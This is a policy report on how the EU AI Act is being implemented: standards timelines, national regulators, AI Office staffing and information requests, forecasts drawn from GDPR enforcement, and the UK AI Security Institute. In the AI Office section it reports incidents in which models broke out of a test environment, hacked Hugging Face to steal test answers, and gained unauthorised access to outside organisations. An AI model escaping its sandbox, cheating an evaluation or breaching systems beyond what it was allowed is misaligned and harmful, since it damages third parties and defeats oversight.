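These projections rest on a single case. A draft could move faster if it passes its enquiry, or slower if it is more disputed. Still, CEN and CENELEC look very unlikely to finish the whole set by their target of late 2026. If the projections hold, companies would have the standards on data and bias only about three months before the duties for listed high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027, which is little time to rebuild a training dataset. The Commission may also have to extend its request for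 the standards, which expires on 28 February 2027.

### Faster ways to write guidance

ISO and IEC, the worldwide counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, published a standard on a similar subject, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, seven months after the Commission's request. It describes how an organisation can set up a management system for AI. If the Commission had accepted it, Europe could have had a quality management standard years earlier.

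Commission officials assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and decided it did not fit the AI Act. In ISO's management standards, risk generally means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. A company could manage risks to its own objectives well and still sell a hiring tool that discriminates. CEN and CENELEC have since moved to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but following it will not give companies a presumption of conformity with the Act.

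In a law that took effect on 1 January 2021, the US Congress ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework almost 25 months later, on 26 January 2023. Its staff consulted widely but kept control of the text, which didn't need an outside body's vote or have to match a statute clause by clause. In July 2024, NIST added a profile on generative AI, about nine months after President Biden asked for one.

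The EU was faster still when it used a similar method. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose models covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Drafting began on 30 September 2024, and the Commission published the final text just over nine months later, on 10 July 2025. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment, but the experts did not need their consensus, and the national standards bodies had no vote. The Code came out about ten weeks after the Act's deadline but three weeks before the rules for these models began to apply.

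Signing the Code does not shift the burden of proof in a developer's favour, because the Code carries no presumption of conformity. But the Act lets developers rely on the Code until a harmonised standard exists, so the Commission is under little pressure to request one and had not done so by October 2026. JTC 21 would also struggle to take on the work. If the Commission made a request in late 2026 and the standard took as long as EN 18286, it would be cited in early 2030, when its assumptions about leading models would be badly out of date.

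### Who sits on the committees

Critics say large companies have too much influence over standards that have legal effect. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients.

The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, according to a spring 2025 survey. But ETUC cautions that the 146 respondents, out of 195 eligible participants, may not be representative, and counting experts doesn't measure who writes the most text. The Commission holds no official figures on affiliations, and the committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who their colleagues work for.

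Trade unions have a more practical complaint, which ETUC set out at a CEN-CENELEC event in January 2026. ETUC said that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part, and that national bodies hold the votes. To influence all of them, the unions would need an expert in each of 34 countries. ETUC can submit a formal opinion, but it says this right has "limited teeth".

CEN and CENELEC answer that JTC 21 has drawn the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation and that a task group led by ETUC is working to include more people. A small-business association chairs the working group that wrote EN 18286. The European consumer organisation ANEC also contributed from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The Commission adds that companies are the main users of these standards and have much of the necessary expertise. This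 is a fair reason to have them on the committee, but it doesn't justify keeping their names secret.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has focused on the secrecy. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she raised the lack of public access to the committee's agendas, minutes and membership. The Commission had argued that drafts are not yet law and that releasing preparatory papers would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. She was not satisfied, and on 27 November she asked the Commission for more transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

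Publishing a list of members would take very little time. Giving more groups a real say would probably slow the drafting, because each new participant can object and many would need training. The small drafting group of October 2025 limited participation in order to draft faster.

### Whether the science is ready

The other main criticism is that researchers do not yet know enough to standardise some of these subjects. The Commission wants criteria that an auditor can verify objectively. An engineer can specify a load and a test for a lift, but researchers have several measures of fairness for a hiring system, which can conflict, and no agreed figure for how large a gap between groups is acceptable. *Making digital regulation work*, a study from April 2025, lists threshold-based standards among the challenges of the process.

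The order in which the drafts have advanced partly supports this criticism. EN 18286, which mostly covers a company's procedures, was finished first. The drafts on bias and datasets, which need measures of quality, had not reached public enquiry by July 2026. But the risk management draft was also late, even though it is largely about procedures too, so immature science cannot be the whole explanation.

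JTC 21's secretariat accepts that the work is new and treats this as a reason to take time over consensus. CEN and CENELEC can also correct a standard in a later edition. Neither approach produces a test that researchers have not yet devised, and nor would more drafters or fewer votes. An earlier start might also have helped less than it seems, because a committee that finished in 2022 would have standardised tests for systems that existed before ChatGPT.

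## Setting up the AI Act's regulators

Lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in 2026, citing delays in setting up regulators as well as in preparing standards. National authorities enforce the Act for most AI systems, while only the European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models. The Commission opened the AI Office months before the Act entered into force, but most governments seem to have missed the deadline for setting up their own authorities.

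### The national authorities

Every member state had to designate at least two authorities by 2 August 2025. A *notifying authority* approves the organisations that check certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. A *market surveillance authority* checks systems already on the market, can fine companies and acts as the country's single point of contact. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that in March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states.

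The list is an imperfect guide to which countries met the deadline, because a government may have chosen an authority that the Commission had not yet listed. If the list was up to date, at most eight of the 27 member states had a contact point on time.

It is unclear how many of the 19 have since caught up, but some gaps remained in August 2026. Denmark still had not designated a national supervisor, so Danes had no way to complain under the Act's new transparency rules, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape* reported that Ireland was due to open its own AI office that month. On 3 August the Commission said that effective enforcement would depend on governments designating their authorities properly and giving them adequate resources, which suggests that not all 27 had done so.

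Outsiders know even less about the authorities' budgets and staff. The Act, as passed in 2024, required governments to report on both to the Commission by 2 August 2025 and every two years after that. The Commission must share the reports with the AI Board, where each member state has one representative, but the Act doesn't require it to publish them.

A missing authority matters most where a rule already applies. Since February 2025, the Act has banned employers from using AI to read workers' emotions, with narrow exceptions. A country without a market surveillance authority has no AI regulator to enforce that ban. The lack of a notifying authority also delays product certification, because this authority must approve testing organisations before they can certify products.

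Marcelin notes that researchers worry the Act's effect could be uneven because so much of its enforcement is national. The 2026 amendment moved some of this work to the AI Office in Brussels, which now supervises AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. This makes companies' treatment depend less on where they are based, but it gave the Office more work just as enforcement began.

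### Building the AI Office

The Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). It could do so before the Act was law because the Office is part of the Commission and needed no one else's vote. The Office began work on 21 February, according to Werner's *New European AI Office to Implement AI Act* (2024).

In May 2024 the Commission said the Office would employ more than 140 people, and by mid-2026 it did. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told a member of Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Fewer than a third of the staff therefore worked in the unit that deals with the most dangerous models.

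The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) counted 36 people in that unit in late July. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the Office to monitor AI companies. If all 38 were new, the Office would have had about 180 staff. But the New York Times counted only about 40 people in the safety unit at the end of September, so the 38 may have been mostly the existing team, or may have joined other units.

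Five members of Parliament from several political groups warned the Commission in May that the Office's resources did not seem to match its future tasks. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That is about four times the size of the safety unit, though other units also do some of the supervision.

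The Office's outside advisers started much later than its staff. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, and the Advisory Forum, which represents industry, civil society and academia, began their two-year terms at the start of June 2026. By then the duties for general-purpose models had applied for ten months, without a panel to alert the Office formally to models it suspected of posing a serious risk across the EU. Such an alert can lead to an official evaluation. The Advisory Forum elected its co-chairs and adopted its rules of procedure only at its second meeting, on 16 November, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

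The table counts completed months from the Commission's proposal of the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and from its decision creating the Office.

| Milestone | Date | Months since the proposal | Months since the Office's creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal existence of the Office | 24 January 2024 | 33 | 0 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 51 | 18 |
| Terms of panel and forum begin | 1–4 June 2026 | 61 | 28 |
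| Binding powers over model makers | 2 August 2026 | 63 | 30 |
| First formal information requests | Week of 24 August 2026 | 64 | 31 |
| Requests about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents | By 9 October 2026 | 65 | 32 |
| Further questions to both companies | November 2026 | 66–67 | 33 |
| First enforcement decision | None by 6 December 2026 | More than 67 | More than 34 |

### The first requests

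The Commission used its new powers within four weeks of getting them. In late August 2026 it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia, and that the requests were the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

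The Office made these requests 31 months after it was created. Lawmakers had withheld its powers until August 2026, which accounts for the first 30 months, so a faster start-up could have brought the first binding request forward by no more than a few weeks. But the Office had been holding what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers since 2025, and companies had been giving it information. If these talks count as its core job, the Office began doing that job in 2025, before it could compel anyone.

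The copyright requests show the limits of that arrangement. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests went to developers that had not published the required form on their training data or had not answered informal questions. Until August 2026, developers did not risk a fine for failing to publish the form.

Two incidents disclosed in July 2026 gave the Office its first serious case. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, complained about the OpenAI breach: "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

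The Commission asked about these incidents roughly ten weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. The news agency dpa-AFX reported the questions around 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Office had first relied on documents the companies volunteered but judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews story relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). It had been able to demand answers since 2 August, so part of the ten-week delay was due to its decision to try voluntary disclosure first.

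In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to a report summarised by Uuk, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their security and risk assessment. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

### What can follow a request

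The Act gives the Commission four main powers over the makers of general-purpose models.

| Step | Article of the Act | What the Commission can do | Used by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | 91 | Demand documents and answers | Yes |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test a model or appoint experts to do so, and demand access to it | None announced |
| Corrective measures | 93 | Require the company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None announced |
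| Fine | 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, after which the company risks a fine for failing to reply. The Commission doesn't have to take the steps in order and can fine a company without testing its model. But an evaluation must raise serious and substantiated concern before the Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A company can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

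Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Opening an investigation would not be an enforcement decision, so it is still unknown how long the Office will take to make its first.

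The Commission may also find that the Act doesn't cover the incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both companies' models broke out during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts had questioned that interpretation in October. If the experts are right, more staff would not help the Office act on these incidents, and lawmakers would have to amend the Act to cover similar ones in future.

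### Whether the Office can check what companies tell it

Before August 2026, the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos, which has strong hacking abilities. Virkkunen told Parliament that from August companies would have to answer information requests and, where necessary, give access to their models. The Office therefore no longer needs a company's consent to test a model, but it still needs people who can design the tests and interpret the results. Its safety unit of about 40 people has to cover the risks of biological attacks, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI at every leading company.

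Critics doubt that the Office is keeping up. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) quotes Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, as saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. It also summarises a New York Times investigation, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that limited staff and budget had hampered enforcement and that the Office was still building its technical expertise.

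To add expertise, the Commission appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, with model testing among his subjects, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It also launched a confidential channel for employees of AI companies to report violations. These reports could help a small team decide where to look, but only if employees are willing to come forward.

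In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that work on AI policy, published an open letter to the EU's national leaders. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of Parliament joined them. They wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with the Act's stronger measures where needed, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies declare, because the Act's most demanding duties rest largely on companies' own statements.

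The letter gave computing power and evaluation results as examples of what to verify. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a company that understated how much computing it used could escape the extra duties. To check a company's test results, the Office would need to repeat at least some of the tests, and a power to demand documents does not give it the access, computing power or skilled staff to do so.

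The European Commission's stated position is more cautious than the letter's. The Commission calls compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice", said that this would not change in August, and points out that most of the relevant companies have signed the Code of Practice. Virkkunen has also said that the Commission is ready to take all necessary steps to make companies comply. Starting with dialogue is reasonable for a small office because it can clear up misunderstandings without a legal dispute. Dialogue works less well for checking a company's claims, because the company chooses much of the evidence. The Office has already found such evidence insufficient in its first serious case.

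Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that better access would still leave some of the companies' judgements hidden. A developer decides what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and it doesn't have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public classification that would reveal such choices without telling companies how to make them. This could make companies' reports easier to compare, but the Office's staff would still have to judge whether the choices were good. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, which would let officials observe them much more closely but would require more specialists than the safety unit now has.

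## What GDPR enforcement suggests about the AI Act

The Commission has not yet fined anyone under the AI Act, so any estimate of when it will do so has to rely on older laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use personal data, has eight years of enforcement records. Like the AI Act, it applies directly in every member state, covers foreign companies and caps its largest fines at a share of worldwide turnover.

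The Commission proposed the GDPR on 25 January 2012, and Parliament and Council adopted it in April 2016. It entered into force on 24 May 2016, 51 months after the proposal, and companies had to comply from 25 May 2018, 76 months after the proposal. The AI Act went from proposal to entry into force a year faster. However, regulators could issue fines under the GDPR from the first day its duties applied, while the AI Office had to wait a year after the duties it enforces began to apply.

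### The first large fines

The table shows completed months from the complaint, or from the start of the inquiry if the regulator acted on its own initiative. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

| Regulator and company | Start | Decision | Months | Fine | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Google | Complaint, 25 May 2018 | 21 January 2019 | 7 | €50 million | France's top administrative court upheld it in June 2020 |
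| Ireland, Twitter | Inquiry, 22 January 2019 | 9 December 2020 | 22 | €450,000 | Twitter did not appeal |
| Ireland, WhatsApp | Inquiry, 10 December 2018 | 20 August 2021 | 32 | €225 million | Still in court in 2026 |
| Ireland, Facebook and Instagram | Complaints, 25 May 2018 | 31 December 2022 | 55 | €390 million | Meta appealed |
| Ireland, Meta's data transfers to the US | Inquiry, August 2020 | 12 May 2023 | 32 | €1.2 billion | Meta appealed, with no final judgment reported |

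The Google, Facebook and Instagram cases are the most useful comparison because the Austrian campaign group noyb brought complaints against all three services on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. It accused them of forcing users to consent to the use of their data. The European Data Protection Board's *The CNIL’s restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019) reports that the French regulator, CNIL, also received a complaint from a French group acting for 10,000 people. CNIL fined Google within eight months, while Ireland's Data Protection Commission took four years longer over Facebook and Instagram.

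CNIL could act alone because Google's Irish subsidiary did not yet make the relevant decisions about users' data. On the day of the fine, noyb (2019) pointed out that Google would come under the Irish regulator the next day. If that change had happened a year earlier, this complaint would probably have gone to the Irish regulator too.

Complainants often count from an earlier date than regulators do. Max Schrems, who later founded noyb, first complained about Facebook's transfers of data to the US in June 2013, under the law the GDPR replaced. The decision of May 2023 took 118 months if counted from that complaint, instead of 32. The longer figure fairly measures how long Schrems waited, but it includes almost five years before the GDPR applied.

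A fine can also remain unpaid for years. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts its fines since May 2018 at €4.04 billion, but the state receives each fine only once a court has confirmed it. WhatsApp challenged its fine in the Irish courts and also sued in the EU's General Court over the role other countries' regulators had played. The General Court declared that case inadmissible in December 2022, Agence Europe reported. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) overturned that ruling on 10 February 2026 and sent the case back for a decision on the merits. By then, 86 months after the inquiry began, the EU courts had settled only that WhatsApp could sue.

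The Irish courts have had to answer similarly basic questions. In June 2025 the High Court agreed to decide, before hearing LinkedIn's appeal against another fine, what kind of appeal a company can bring against a GDPR fine. Appeals can also delay the orders that accompany a fine. The Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million in April 2025 and ordered it to bring its data transfers to China into line with the GDPR within six months or suspend them. That November a judge put these requirements on hold until the courts had heard TikTok's appeal, although TikTok had to tell its users more about the transfers.

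### Why the cross-border cases were slow

Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one *lead authority*, the regulator in the country where it has its EU head office. For most big American technology companies that country is Ireland, as Business Recorder's *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine* (2026) explains. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, which can object. If the regulators cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, settles the dispute, and the lead authority must follow its ruling.

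Regulators disagreed over all three inquiries in the table that the Irish regulator opened on its own initiative, but the disputes took less time than the investigations.

| Irish inquiry | Months from start to draft decision | Months from draft to final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 16 | 6 |
| WhatsApp | 24 | 7 |
| Meta's data transfers | 22 | 10 |

The stage after the draft took between a quarter and a third of the time in each case and led to tougher penalties. The Irish regulator had proposed a fine of no more than €50 million for WhatsApp and none for Meta's transfers, but the Board made it raise WhatsApp's fine and impose one on Meta. WhatsApp objects to the Board's role and called the Board an "unelected authority" in a statement to The Irish Times.

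Some disputes continued after the decisions. In December 2022 the Board told the Irish regulator to open new investigations into how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp handled sensitive data. The regulator sued, arguing that the Board had no power to order this, and lost in January 2025, 25 months after the order.

Limited staff probably slowed the investigations. The Irish regulator had about 110 employees at the end of 2018, when it was responsible for many of the world's largest technology companies. By the end of 2025 it had 295 employees and an annual budget of €29 million. Companies also slowed some inquiries by going to court. Meta's legal challenge suspended the inquiry into its data transfers to the US for several months, until May 2021.

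The GDPR set time limits for the European Data Protection Board to resolve disputes but none for the investigations that came first. Differences in national procedures also hindered cooperation between regulators, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*.

Cross-border procedure cannot explain every delay, however. Maynooth University reported a breach of staff email accounts to the Irish regulator in November 2018. No foreign regulator had a say in the case, and the fine was only €40,000, but the decision came six years later. The regulator may have put its staff on more urgent work, but that would still mean it had too few staff.

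Official statistics better reflect ordinary cases. The Commission's 2024 review of the GDPR, which drew on data from the Board, counted more than 6,600 fines worth about €4.2 billion. The median time to handle a complaint ranged from one to 12 months across countries. Most complaints are much simpler than an inquiry into Meta, so these figures are weak evidence of how long a regulator needs to investigate a large company.

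In January 2025, noyb used the Board's statistics to calculate that only 1.3 per cent of cases between 2018 and 2023 had ended in a fine, and presented this as evidence of weak enforcement. But noyb is not a neutral source, because its work is filing complaints and it has sued the Irish regulator for failing to investigate some of them. Many cases also end without a fine for good reasons, such as when the company gives the complainant what they asked for. The figure is better evidence that fines are rare than that regulators should have imposed more.

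Fines also vary widely between countries. In 2025 they totalled €13,300 in Denmark, €23,350 in Sweden and over €530 million in Ireland, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq of the Board's 2025 report. Denmark is a special case because its courts impose the fines. Still, a company that breaks the same rule in two countries can face very different risks.

### Adding deadlines

The EU has since passed a second law to speed up cross-border cases. The Commission proposed it in July 2023, and negotiators reached a deal in June 2025. The EU published it on 12 December 2025 as Regulation 2025/2518, according to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules*. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 and will apply from 2 April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR began to apply.

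A new EU regulation will normally give regulators 15 months to complete a GDPR investigation. They can take 12 more months in particularly complex cases and must finish simple ones within 12 months, according to Digital Watch's *New EU rules aim to accelerate GDPR complaint handling*. The regulation also sets common criteria for accepting a complaint and gives both sides a clear right to be heard, eucrim reports.

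These limits might not have made the early Irish cases much faster. The regulator took 24 months to produce a draft decision on WhatsApp and 22 on Meta's transfers, both over the normal limit but within the extended one, and a regulator would claim the extension for a case against a large technology company. The limits should do more to speed up cases like the university's, which can wait for years because nothing forces a regulator to finish them. But that case involved only one country, and the new regulation covers only cross-border cases.

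### Where the comparison fits

The AI Act divides enforcement between Brussels and the member states, so the comparison has to be made separately for each part.

| Feature | GDPR | AI Act: general-purpose models | AI Act: most high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Lead authority, with the Board settling disputes | The Commission | National authorities, with no lead authority |
| Enforcer's experience | Mostly existing regulators | Office created in 2024 | New bodies, and existing ones with new duties |
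| Deadline for a decision | None before April 2027 | None | Depends on national law |
| Appeals | National courts, and EU courts over the Board's rulings | EU courts | National courts |

The GDPR comparison fits poorly for general-purpose models. The Commission does not need 26 other regulators to accept its draft decision, so the delays caused by disputes between regulators should disappear. Companies also have only one court system to appeal to. The investigation, which took up most of the time in Ireland, remains comparable. A small team has to build a case against a company that knows far more about its own technology, and the team has no deadline for finishing.

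*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the European Commission's procedure. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings, give it access to the file and allow it at least 21 days to reply. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, but each new request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. It could therefore fine a company as late as 2036 for an infringement that ended in 2026, or later if a court case paused the time limit.

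The comparison fits high-risk systems better, because national authorities will enforce those rules with very different budgets and levels of interest. However, the AI Act has no lead authority for these systems, so Spain's regulator can act against a hiring tool sold in Spain without waiting for the regulator in the maker's home country. The AI Act should avoid the long queue of cases that formed in Dublin, but some countries may again fine companies while others rarely do.

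Inexperienced regulators could make enforcement of the AI Act slower than enforcement of the GDPR. The GDPR relied on existing regulators, and France's had been working since 1978. Some countries are also giving AI duties to existing bodies, but this helps only if those bodies have time for them. In 2025 the Irish data protection regulator already had a deputy commissioner whose responsibilities included the AI Act. That year the complaints it received rose by 45 per cent, and many complainants had used AI, which made their documents longer and more complex.

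### When the first AI Act fine might come

For general-purpose models, two other EU laws are closer precedents than the GDPR, because the Commission itself enforces them against large technology companies. The Digital Markets Act limits how dominant platforms can treat their competitors and users, and the Digital Services Act regulates how online platforms handle content and advertising. The next table applies the timing of cases under these laws, and of the Irish GDPR cases, to OpenAI and Anthropic, starting from the Commission's information requests in October 2026 or from the formal proceedings that could follow in December or January.

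| Precedent | Months to the fine | Same interval for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act, Apple and Meta (March 2024 to April 2025) | 12 from opening | December 2027 or January 2028 |
| Digital Services Act, X (December 2023 to December 2025) | 23 from opening | November or December 2028 |
| GDPR, Twitter | 22 from inquiry | August 2028 |
| GDPR, WhatsApp and Meta's transfers | 32 from inquiry | June 2029 |

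On this basis, the Commission would issue its first fine for a substantive breach between December 2027 and June 2029, most likely in 2028. That is 16 to 34 months after it gained its powers, and roughly six and a half to eight years after it proposed the Act. A fine in May 2027, based on the timing of the French case against Google, seems too early for an office that has never run such a case and is relying on an untested reading of the Act.

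The range assumes that the Commission will fine someone. It may instead accept commitments or conclude that the Act's exemption for research covers what happened, and the wait for a first fine would then restart with its next case. The Commission will also have fewer possible cases at first, because it cannot enforce the rules until August 2027 against models already on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. American pressure could delay a fine further, though Tech Policy Press reported that the Commission still announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act.

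A fine for obstructing an investigation could come sooner. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* says the Commission can fine a company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuses access to its model. Such conduct is much easier to prove than a failure to manage risk. In May 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it about the takeover of WhatsApp, less than five months after sending its formal objections. A similar fine under the AI Act could come in 2027 if a company gives the Commission grounds for one.

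The first fine over a high-risk system will probably take longer, because the duties for those systems start on 2 December 2027. If a case takes between 7 months, like the French Google case, and 32 months, like the slower Irish inquiries, the first fine would come between July 2028 and August 2030. A national authority could fine a company for a prohibited practice before then, because those penalties have been available since August 2025.

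Regulators may be able to give people some protection before issuing a fine. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection regulator used the GDPR to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about a month. Italy did not have to wait for a lead authority because OpenAI had no EU head office at the time. In urgent cases, the Commission can similarly keep a general-purpose model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach, even before it opens formal proceedings. It could use this power years before its first fine, provided its staff can recognise a dangerous model quickly enough.

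## Building the UK's AI Security Institute

Britain built up its AI Security Institute's staff first, whereas the EU gave its AI Office legal powers over AI companies while the office's safety unit was still small. The institute has more than 100 technical experts but no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It is the fastest well-documented case of a government building AI expertise, with staff testing unreleased models within about ten months of the project's announcement.

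### From one researcher to a hundred

In April 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary announced a taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million in initial funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and entrepreneur, became its chair in June. The taskforce sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had roughly 1,500 civil servants. Only one of them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a researcher in frontier AI (the most advanced models). He had paused his PhD to join in April.

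On 7 September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that in 11 weeks it had assembled researchers with more than 50 years of combined experience. Hogarth's second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), gave the total as 150 years by 30 October. Hogarth counted the weeks from late June, so his figures exclude the first two months after the announcement.

Sunak said in late October that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, and the government launched it at the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

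On 5 February 2024, Hogarth announced in *AI Safety Institute* (2024) that the institute had begun pre-deployment tests of leading companies' models. He did not name the models or say when the first test took place. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) adds that the Chancellor mentioned one such test in the 2024 Budget, again without identifying the model. The institute published its first results in May 2024, from tests of models that were already public.

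| Milestone | Date | Calendar months since April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal: ministers announce the taskforce | April 2023 | 0 |
| Chair arrives | June 2023 | 2 |
| Legal existence: ministers launch the institute | November 2023 | 7 |
| First use: pre-deployment tests under way | By 5 February 2024 | 10 at most |
| First published test results | May 2024 | 13 |
| 16 models tested | November 2024 | 19 |
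| More than 100 technical staff | By mid-2026 | 38 at most |
| Binding powers | None by November 2026 | At least 43 |

First use could be dated earlier. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute has evaluated advanced models since November 2023, seven months after the announcement. The February date is safer because testing models before release was the job that companies and governments had agreed on at Bletchley.

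The government also promised long-term funding. The institute would receive the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, as long as it could show that it still needed the money, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). By 2026 the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year. In October 2026 the Chancellor added £120 million for testing new systems and developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is nearly two years of the existing budget, but the effect on annual spending depends on how many years the money has to cover.

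### What "years of experience" leaves out

The taskforce measured its progress by combined years of experience, which Hogarth called the institute's "core KPI" (key performance indicator). This suited the first few months, when the main task was to persuade experienced people to join a government that could not match company pay, but it is a poor measure of whether the institute could test a model.

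In early 2024 the institute's 23 technical researchers had 168 years of experience between them, an average of about seven years each. This total does not show the size of the team, because one veteran can add as much to it as four junior researchers. It also does not show whether anyone on the team understands a particular subject, such as biological weapons.

It also doesn't show how much of their time people gave or how long they stayed. Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post at Oxford. David Krueger of Cambridge returned to academia after six months. Hogarth announced in October 2023 that Rumman Chowdhury was joining as a research director, but by February she had agreed to work with the institute in other ways.

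The measure also did not track the institute's output. It grew by about 100 years in the seven weeks before the summit but by only 18 from November to January, when the institute started testing unreleased models. The May 2024 progress report instead gave a headcount of more than 30 technical researchers, which is easier to compare with other bodies and with Hogarth's target of 50 to 60 by the end of that year.

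### Why it was fast

The government could set up the taskforce without a new law because it was part of an existing department, DSIT, which already had a budget, a payroll and legal authority to spend. The PCAOB, by contrast, could not be set up until Congress passed an Act. The taskforce followed the same Treasury controls and conflict-of-interest rules as the rest of DSIT, and DSIT's ministers answered for it in Parliament, although Hogarth described it as a start-up.

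The Prime Minister's backing removed other obstacles. Hogarth reported jointly to Sunak and the technology secretary. Sunak's office released Oliver Ilott, who had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office, to become the taskforce's director, and Downing Street's data science team helped provide computing power. Sunak also announced that leading AI companies would give the taskforce early access to their models, which an ordinary ministry unit would have struggled to arrange. The institute still communicates directly with Downing Street. Its directors sent their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) there at the end of November.

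Hogarth's own contribution is harder to judge. As a chair from the technology industry, he probably found it easier to win researchers over than a career official would have, but there is no way to know how an official would have done in the summer of 2023.

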